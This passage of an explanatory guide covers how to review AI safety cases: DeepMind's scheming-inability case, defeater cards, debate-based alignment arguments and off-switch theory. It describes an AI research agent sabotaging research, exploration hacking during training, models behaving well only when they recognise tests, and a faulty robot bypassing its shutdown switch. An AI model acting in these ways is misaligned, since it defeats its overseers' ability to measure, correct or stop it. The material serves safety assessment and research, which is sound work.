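DeepMind often cited evidence for a claim without explaining how the evidence supported it. For example, it cited "expert consensus" that a scheming model would need at least basic situational awareness. The reviewers found that neither of the two sources cited establishes a minimum level. They also looked for the "threat modelling and examples" behind the claim about human oversight, and found a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

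More tests of the same kind would help only up to a point. The reviewers say that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so reaching that standard would take about three billion tests. No AI developer could meet the standard this way. It is too strict to be a fair reason for rejecting one company's case, but it shows why a few dozen tests cannot establish that a model is incapable of something.

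### Unresolved defeaters and DeepMind's side

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Developers can resolve a defeater with new evidence, a better argument or a narrower claim. If they can't, they should estimate the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable.

The review's appendix lists 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had noted in its own paper. For instance, DeepMind warned that the human results used for comparison were few and noisy and should be taken "with a pinch of salt". It still expected the case to hold in the near future, including for the model's immediate successors over the next four months. The reviewers object that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why it accepted them.

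DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review contains no reply from the company. The reviewers praise the case's clear structure and open discussion of its weaknesses, and say its gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make a real decision. The model's public documentation cites it, but DeepMind's safety framework describes this part of its approach as exploratory. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, which are much stricter than those for a research paper. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped develop the framework and guidance they used, and some of their criticisms are about departures from that guidance. Breaking the rules of a notation is not dangerous in itself, but their objections to the top claim and the tests would apply in any format.

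### The same argument at a robot company

A customer might want to reuse a developer's safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) tried this with DeepMind's argument. This was not a revision by DeepMind. The team invented a company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5.

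They found that the case was little use to RobotCorp as it stood, because it relied on Google's oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. They argue that this really made it a control case, meaning one that depends on the safeguards around a model. RobotCorp also needs a much stricter threshold than the one in the April review, because it counts a single death, or a loss of more than $10 million, as unacceptable.

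Barrett and colleagues add that DeepMind's claims about stealth and situational awareness both rest on the same proxy-evaluation method. This matters because either claim is supposed to support the conclusion if the other is wrong. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, both claims are wrong 1% of the time. If half of each claim's risk comes from the same flaw in the method, both are wrong about 5% of the time.

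The team added safeguards to RobotCorp's own safety case, including physical limits on the robots that do not depend on the software. It also changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund the work needed to show that deployment was safe. Most of the evidence for the new safeguards does not exist yet, and the team expects to drop DeepMind's inability argument from later versions.

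The draft also shows why reviewers should add up the probabilities. Its top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The team allots half of that risk to human malice, a quarter to mistakes, and a quarter (1 in 40,000) to scheming. Scheming could cause harm through the robots' code or through RobotCorp's other systems. The claim about the robots' code uses the whole 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for the other systems. The team acknowledges that it has neither settled this last split nor explained where the 1 in 10,000 came from.

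### Defeater cards

Reviewers often describe defeaters too vaguely for anyone to act on. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) say that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work." They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, and designed a card for recording its what, why, who, when, where and how.

Here is a complete card for the hospital's claim about drug doses. All the details are invented.

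| Section | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | ID, tag and type | DOSE-03; children's doses; evidence |
| | Version, date and status | 1.1; 20 November 2026; open |
| What? | Affected claim | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries give a wrong drug dose |
| | Description | Only 60 of the 3,000 summaries were for children |
| | Source | A pharmacist noticed the problem in the test report |
| Why? | Rationale | With no errors in 60 summaries, the error rate for children could still be almost 5% |
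| | Underlying assumption | The model may make more errors with children's doses, which often depend on weight |
| | Severity | High, because a wrong dose could kill a child |
| Who? | Automated tools | None |
| | Human reviewers | A children's pharmacist and a statistician |
| When? | Trigger | The notes include a dose based on weight |
| | Frequency | About 20 summaries a day |
| | Phase | Testing before deployment |
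| Where? | Component | The language model |
| | Operational context | Children's wards and the emergency department |
| How? | Monitoring and mitigation | Keep the model away from children's notes until pharmacists have checked 3,000 trial summaries that doctors do not see |
| | Reliability and validity | Insert 50 wrong doses and count how many the pharmacists catch |
| | Limitations | Collecting the summaries will take about five months |
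| | Residual risk | A clean result would still allow an error rate of almost 1 in 1,000 |
| Comments | Notes | The developer suggested a warning label. The pharmacist replied that busy doctors ignore labels |

The card shows a problem with the wording of the claim. Children account for 2% of the summaries. If almost 5% of their summaries had a wrong dose and all the others had the correct dose, the overall error rate would still be just under 1 in 1,000. The hospital's claim could therefore be true even if the model were dangerous for children, so the safety case needs a separate claim for them.

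A completed card can still contain weak reasoning. In Gohar and colleagues' example of a drone's collision-avoidance system, delays of more than 1.5 seconds count as breaking a two-second limit, with no explanation. They also warn about "defeater hacking", in which a team lists many small problems to look thorough but leaves out the serious ones. So far they have shown that people can fill in the cards for a few systems, but not that the cards lead to better decisions.

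Experts may also disagree about which defeaters are good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) examined how two safety experts rated defeaters written by a language model. For a car's cruise control system, the experts gave the same score to the stated reason in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced 57% agreement, given how often each expert used each score. Agreement was higher on other parts of the defeaters, but never more than moderate.

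Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to rate defeaters more consistently. But the software learned from experts' scores, so it could repeat their mistakes. If two reviewers disagree about a defeater, it seems better to record both views than to average their scores.

### Assurance practice and the Nimrod Review

Safety engineers have written safety cases for decades, starting in the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that people who write safety cases for AI alignment neglect much of the established practice. In established industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development, use it to identify hazards and change the design, and update it until the system is retired. AI developers tend to write one after training and treat the system as safe because they found no problems with it.

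Engineers judge an aircraft's safety by the decisions made throughout its design as well as by its test flights. Feakins and colleagues point to a published AI safety case template that supports a claim of "no risk" from new kinds of cyberattack with evidence but no argument connecting the two. AI developers can't cite the success of safety cases in other fields as a reason for trust unless they adopt the methods that made those safety cases useful.

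Engineers can calculate how the shape of an aircraft's wing affects its strength, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from how developers trained it. A safety case for an AI system therefore has to rely more on testing than one for an aircraft does. The developer can still document which hazards it considered, how it changed the training in response, and who can stop a release.

Feakins and colleagues warn that careless safety cases lead to "paper safety", in which the document only confirms what everyone already believed. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

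BAE Systems prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork, and it missed the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe. BAE Systems also left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

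The people who prepared the Nimrod safety case assumed the aircraft was safe, and this shaped their search for evidence that it was. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake with a model that has run for months without a known incident. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to keep attention on the dangers, though Feakins and colleagues say that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases. The April reviewers' counter-cases serve a similar purpose, because they require someone to argue that the system is not safe enough.

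### Who reviews safety cases now

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Because the proposal covers training, it partly answers the criticism that AI safety cases start too late.

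OpenAI introduced safety cases into its process in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards for research, staff use and public release, and the company requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A reviewer should still check each document's structure, since OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration only two months earlier.

OpenAI makes the final decision internally. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI (2026) has also announced a Frontier Governance Framework, which covers reports on its models and advice from outside experts under Californian and EU rules.

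Outside assessors now have more access than the April reviewers did. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) set out the terms of this access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, works with both companies and had already reviewed some of Anthropic's risk reports.

| Reviewer | Access | What it may publish |
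|---|---|---|
| April review team | Mainly public documents | Its own review; DeepMind could comment on a draft |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access similar to that of employees | Its own reports; Anthropic cannot veto them but can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | Their publishing rights are more limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Their own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

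METR's terms at Anthropic look the strongest, because a safety case can fail anywhere and employee-like access makes it easier to follow an argument between parts. At OpenAI, much depends on the agreed scope. An assessor allowed to examine only the test results could confirm every one and still not know whether they support the top claim. Redactions and delays can be reasonable, but assessors should report where the company removed something and whether the missing material affects the conclusion.

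### A review procedure

The April review took four months of one person's time, mostly because the team had to work out things that DeepMind had not published. With full access, a team could follow these steps and stop at the first one the case fails.

1. Ask what decision the case supports, who will make it and how much harm a mistake could cause. Record the answers, along with the version of each document and any material the company withheld.
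2. Have each reviewer read the case alone. Keep everyone's first doubts, including those that the team later drops.
3. Rewrite the top claim so that it names the model version, its tools, its users, the harm in question, the highest acceptable probability and an end date. Ask the developer to accept the new wording. If it won't, return the case.
4. Draw the whole system and list the ways it could cause that harm before reading the developer's own list. Record every difference between the two lists.
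5. Check each step of the argument by assuming that the smaller claims are true and asking whether the larger one could still be false. Add up any probabilities, and record each step that needs another argument.
6. Trace each claim down to its evidence. Note what the developer tested, how it differs from the system people will use, and whether the test could have detected a failure. Mark any claims that rely on the same method.
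7. Write a card for each serious defeater. Ask one reviewer to build the strongest argument against deployment.
8. Send the cards to the developer and keep its replies. Close a defeater only with a written reason.
9. Accept the case, accept it for a narrower use, return it for more work or reject it. Name the person who accepted each remaining risk, and list the changes that would end the approval.

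For the hospital's model, the final entry might read:

> We accept the case for adult patients only, using version 3.2 of the model, until 1 June 2027. The 2,940 adult summaries do not quite support an error rate below 1 in 1,000, so the claim is now "fewer than 1 in 900". DOSE-03 remains open, and the hospital must not use the model for children. One reviewer disagreed with this decision because the pharmacists who checked the summaries also work on the project. Any wrong dose will trigger a new review, and a change to the model or the format of the notes will end this approval. The medical director accepted the remaining risk on 4 December 2026.

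## Use a theorem or a test result in an alignment argument

DeepMind argued in its safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities to cause severe harm. Once a model has those abilities, the developer has to argue that the model will not use them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, call this an alignment safety case. Their example is hypothetical, and its central evidence is a theory of how training works, whereas earlier sketches relied on test results.

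### A research agent trained by debate

The sketch is about an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking data. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

The company trains the agent by having two AI systems debate whether an answer is correct. They narrow the dispute to one small point, which a human judge decides, or a model that imitates one. The systems then receive rewards according to the verdict. The safety case makes four claims:

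1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game gives mostly honest answers, which here means correct ones.
3. The agent stays honest in deployment, because the debates and the training continue.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

### What the debate theorems prove

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts with a simple protocol in which debater A writes out every step of an argument, debater B points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater can always win with a reasonable amount of computing power, even if its opponent has an unlimited amount.

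The main theorem allows for judgements on which people differ. Suppose the debaters are reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and A estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in one study. If B disputes this, human raters look at the study, and A wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

The theorem assumes that small errors in these estimates cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion. For some number K,

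change in Pr[conclusion] < K × largest change in Pr[any one judgement]

The number of human judgements then grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it constant when K is constant, but one dispute takes 192 × (150K)² × ln 100 judgements, or about 20 million for K = 1, because the judge has to detect errors of a sixth of a percentage point. A Lean version of the proof uses different constants, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues tell readers to trust over those in the paper. The theorem guarantees a correct verdict only 60% of the time. A majority vote would need about 130 debates to be right 99% of the time.

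The debaters must also be able to predict human judgements accurately, and people must be able to check the full argument given enough time. The theorem does not cover judges who are consistently wrong about some questions.

Writing out every step of an argument takes a lot of work, so in a recursive debate, one side splits its claim into subclaims and the two sides pursue only one of them. This allows obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the argument has a flaw but neither can find it. For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number is prime, split the possible factors into ten ranges, and say that each range contains none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but cannot tell which.

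*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the job of the second debater, Bob. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob only estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If only one range contains a factor, Bob can give each range a 10% chance of containing it. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points and get a small reward.

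An honest Alice can win if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in Bob's estimates have little effect on the conclusion. Suppose Bob gives each of nine true subclaims a 1% chance of being false. If the conclusion needs all nine, his estimates allow up to a 9% chance that it is false. If it needs only a majority, at least five subclaims must be false for it to fail, so the chance is at most 9%/5, or 1.8%. A mathematical proof usually needs every step, while a conclusion drawn from many separate studies is more like the majority case.

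Under these conditions, if both debaters play close to their best strategies, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is a small allowance for error. With ε = 1%, that is over 95%. If the argument is unstable, Bob can still stop Alice from benefiting from dishonesty, so instability mostly makes the method less useful, not less safe. Developers can make arguments more stable by voting over many pieces of evidence, but safety then depends on that evidence being independent, which the protocol does not check.

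The theorem shows that a good Bob exists, but not that training will produce one. The proof builds Bob with a procedure that needs the correct answers and that Brown-Cohen and colleagues say "cannot be run". The limit on Bob's size includes a factor of at least 2^(2q) for q subclaims, which is 262,144 for nine subclaims.

The July 2026 version of the paper reports that three researchers, now co-authors, found and fixed an error in the original main theorem. It also uses a new definition of stability. Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch before the first version was public. A safety case that depends on a recent theorem should therefore identify the version and who has checked it.

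### Which claims have support

| Claim | What has to be true | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good debaters of a realistic size exist | Theorem, if the conditions hold |
| 1 | Training has stopped improving the debaters | Experiment |
| 1 | The model has not held back during training | Neither |
| 2 | Good play gives roughly the same answers as debating every possible argument | Theorem, if the conditions hold |
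| 2 | Judges are usually right about the final points | Experiment, where someone knows the answer |
| 2 | Arguments about real research questions are stable | Neither |
| 3 | Continued training keeps the error rate low | Experiment, on the deployed set-up |
| 4 | Sabotage takes at least Z bad actions | Neither, only expert judgement |
| 4 | The agent will not take Z bad actions in one run | Calculation, from an assumed error rate |

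Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can currently make a strong alignment argument from the sketch, and they leave the evidence for two of its claims blank.

The biggest gap is probably exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Its rewards would then level off as if it had learned to debate well. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect this, including training one debater further while keeping the other fixed, but they don't know how to rule it out.

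They also expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts. Random mistakes by judges should average out during training, but shared biases will not. A debater might also define a word differently in two subclaims, and a judge who sees only one of them would miss the inconsistency.

The calculation for claim 4 needs care too, because the debate theorem limits only the average number of bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, an average of 1% (ten) are bad, and sabotage requires 20 bad ones. If errors are independent, only about 0.3% of runs have 20 or more. But an agent that takes 20 bad actions in half of its runs and none in the others has the same average, and it can sabotage half of its runs. The safety case therefore needs a separate reason to believe that errors do not cluster.

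Even if every gap were closed, the argument would apply only where a few errors cannot cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues say this condition will probably not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope the argument could still apply to an early system while that system helps with the research needed for later ones.

### Progress in 2026

The most encouraging experimental result comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which compares training by debate with a standard method in which an AI model scores the answers. Debate reduced reward hacking, where a model learns to get high scores without doing the task well. This supports claim 2, but the paper leaves the cases most important to the safety case for future work, namely tasks without automatic evaluation and any effect on scheming or deception.

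*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes the experimental results so far as mixed and says that preventing debaters from exploiting the judge is still an open problem. The finding in its title matters for the sketch because the sketch relies on a model to imitate human judges. A result for people may not carry over to that model, so developers would have to test it separately.

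Theorists have also tried to avoid the assumptions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that prover-estimator debate avoids obfuscation only for problems with sufficiently stable arguments, and proposes another protocol. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful. They prove that a single untrusted model can be enough if the conclusion is robust, meaning it stays the same when a small share of the human judgements change.

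Robustness makes spot checks useful. If changing up to 1% of the judgements cannot alter the conclusion, a cheating model has to falsify more than 1% of them to change it. With 300 random checks, the judge has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false judgement. The full protocol is more complicated because later questions can depend on earlier answers. Other researchers have proved that no single-model protocol works for every computation, so some condition is unavoidable. Both approaches need conclusions that small errors cannot change, and it is still unclear how many real research questions have them.

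### The off-switch game

A theorem can also fail to support a safety claim because its assumptions do not hold in the emergency it is meant for. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and let the human decide.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10:

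| Robot's choice | Good plan | Bad plan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

A rational human allows a good plan and stops a bad one, so the robot does best by leaving the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

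The robot's incentive to defer is weaker if the human makes mistakes. In this example, the robot still prefers to defer as long as the human chooses wrongly less than 40% of the time. If the robot is 99% sure that the plan is good, it defers only if the human is wrong less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

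Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if the robot's code has a mistake in it. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign:

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
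| Risky action, value in the faulty code | 2 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 |

The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but it expects the risky action to beat shutdown for either value of θ, so an order to shut down can't change its decision. In 5% of cases, the code is faulty and θ = 1, and these cases contribute −2.5 to the average result. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

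If the robot has to obey a shutdown order whatever its calculations show, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts the risky one. This yields 1 in the 90% of cases where the code is correct and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.9. The approach works only if the robot cannot avoid the shutdown switch. In another of Carey's examples, the faulty robot takes a route that bypasses the switch, and the average is negative again.

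Carey's example is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the robot reasons correctly from accurate beliefs about what the human might want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case where the robot's model is wrong to future work. But people need an off switch mainly when something has gone wrong, and a wrong model is one of the most likely faults. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module.

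Later work has relaxed some assumptions and found other limits. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes, and describes some of the original assumptions about them as typically unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when an AI and a human each have information the other lacks, the AI may do better by not deferring, even if the human is rational. In its example, the human knows which operating system a computer runs, while the AI knows which system a piece of code was written for.

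### What 3,000 clean tests show

Tests avoid some of these assumptions but bring their own. If a model fails with probability p in each independent test, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 tests, the limit is about 0.1%. The true rate could be zero, but the result is also consistent with about 1,000 failures in a million uses.

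The 3,000 tests have to be independent. If the developer ran 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the runs count as only 30 tests, and the limit is about 10%. The limit also fails if the developer retrains the model until it passes and then reports the result on the same tests.

The guarantee from testing no longer holds if deployment includes more of the tasks that the tests barely covered, like the children's notes in the hospital example. Suppose only three of the 3,000 tests involved handling payments, but payments make up 10% of real use. Three clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%, so payments alone could cause up to 63,000 failures in a million uses.

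A model that can recognise tests causes a worse problem, because it might behave well only when it detects a check. If it recognises 99% of the 3,000 tests, only about 30 show how it behaves when it doesn't detect a check, so its failure rate in real use could be almost 10%. If it recognises every test, the results put no limit on that rate. The developer usually doesn't know what share of tests the model recognises, so running more may not help. Tests that closely copy real use are better, as are random checks of actual work if the model can't tell which tasks people will check.

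### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Some researchers want guarantees that do not depend on tests catching failures. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a family of approaches, each with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

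Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. A proof's conclusion applies to the physical world only as far as the proof's symbols describe it. Many of the worst risks from AI involve people, economies or living cells, for which nobody has complete equations or measurements. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research priority but says that reliable simplified models of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

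The best reply is that the model doesn't have to be complete if it is cautious enough to include more outcomes than will ever occur. For example, suppose a robot arm moves at up to 2 metres per second, its controller takes 0.1 seconds to react, and its brakes slow it by 10 metres per second every second. At top speed, the arm travels 0.2 metres before braking and another 0.2 metres while stopping. A world model that allows for 0.5 metres can support a proof that the arm never hits a fence, without describing the arm in full detail.

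The same example supports the critics. If worn brakes work only half as well, the arm needs 0.6 metres to stop and can hit the fence, even though the proof is still correct. The company could allow for worn brakes, but only if someone thinks of them. Choosing a safe margin is much harder for an AI system that advises millions of people, because nobody knows the most harmful thing a persuasive message could lead someone to do.

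Recent evidence favours the supporters more on verification than on world models. Language models now write machine-checkable proofs about real software, so the verifier is no longer the obvious obstacle. For world models, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which AI agents learn simplified models of their surroundings with a measurable error. This is promising for contained settings, but as with tests, an error measured in familiar situations is a poor guide to the error in new ones.

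The two sides may disagree more about what the robot arm shows than about the arm itself. Asking for a proof seems reasonable when a system acts through a narrow, well-understood channel, such as a motor, a software permission or Carey's shutdown module. But a claim that a general-purpose AI system is provably safe in the open world goes far beyond current evidence.

### What to call proved, measured or assumed

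A safety case should use "proved" only for what a theorem states, and should include the theorem's conditions. For example, a theorem that a good debating strategy exists does not justify writing "we proved that training finds it." A sentence that uses "proved" should also state whether the theorem describes a simplified system and whether a proof assistant has checked the proof.

The word "measured" is for results from a named version of the system on a described set of tasks, reported with the number of trials and a confidence limit. "The model does not fail" is a prediction, so it also requires the assumption that deployment resembles the tests.

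Everything the conclusion needs beyond the theorem or test result is an assumption, including expert judgement and anything that merely seems obvious. The safety case should include a reason for each assumption and the evidence that would show it to be false. A conclusion that depends on a theorem and an assumption should start with "if", however strong the theorem is. Words like "guaranteed", "provably safe" and "incapable" should appear only in sentences that state the whole guarantee.

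For the research agent, a developer might be tempted to write "Debate training guarantees that our agent is honest." Here is a version with invented results that a reviewer could accept:

> A theorem shows that, in a mathematical model of debate, a debater that plays close to its best strategy answers more than 95% of questions correctly if its arguments are stable and it knows the answer to every subclaim. We tested version 4.1 of the agent on 3,000 research questions drawn at random from last quarter's requests, and it gave 12 wrong answers. With 95% confidence, its error rate on such questions was below 0.65%. We assume that the agent did not hold back during training, that it could not tell these questions from real work, that next quarter's requests will be similar, and that its errors do not cluster in a single run. We have no direct evidence for the first assumption.
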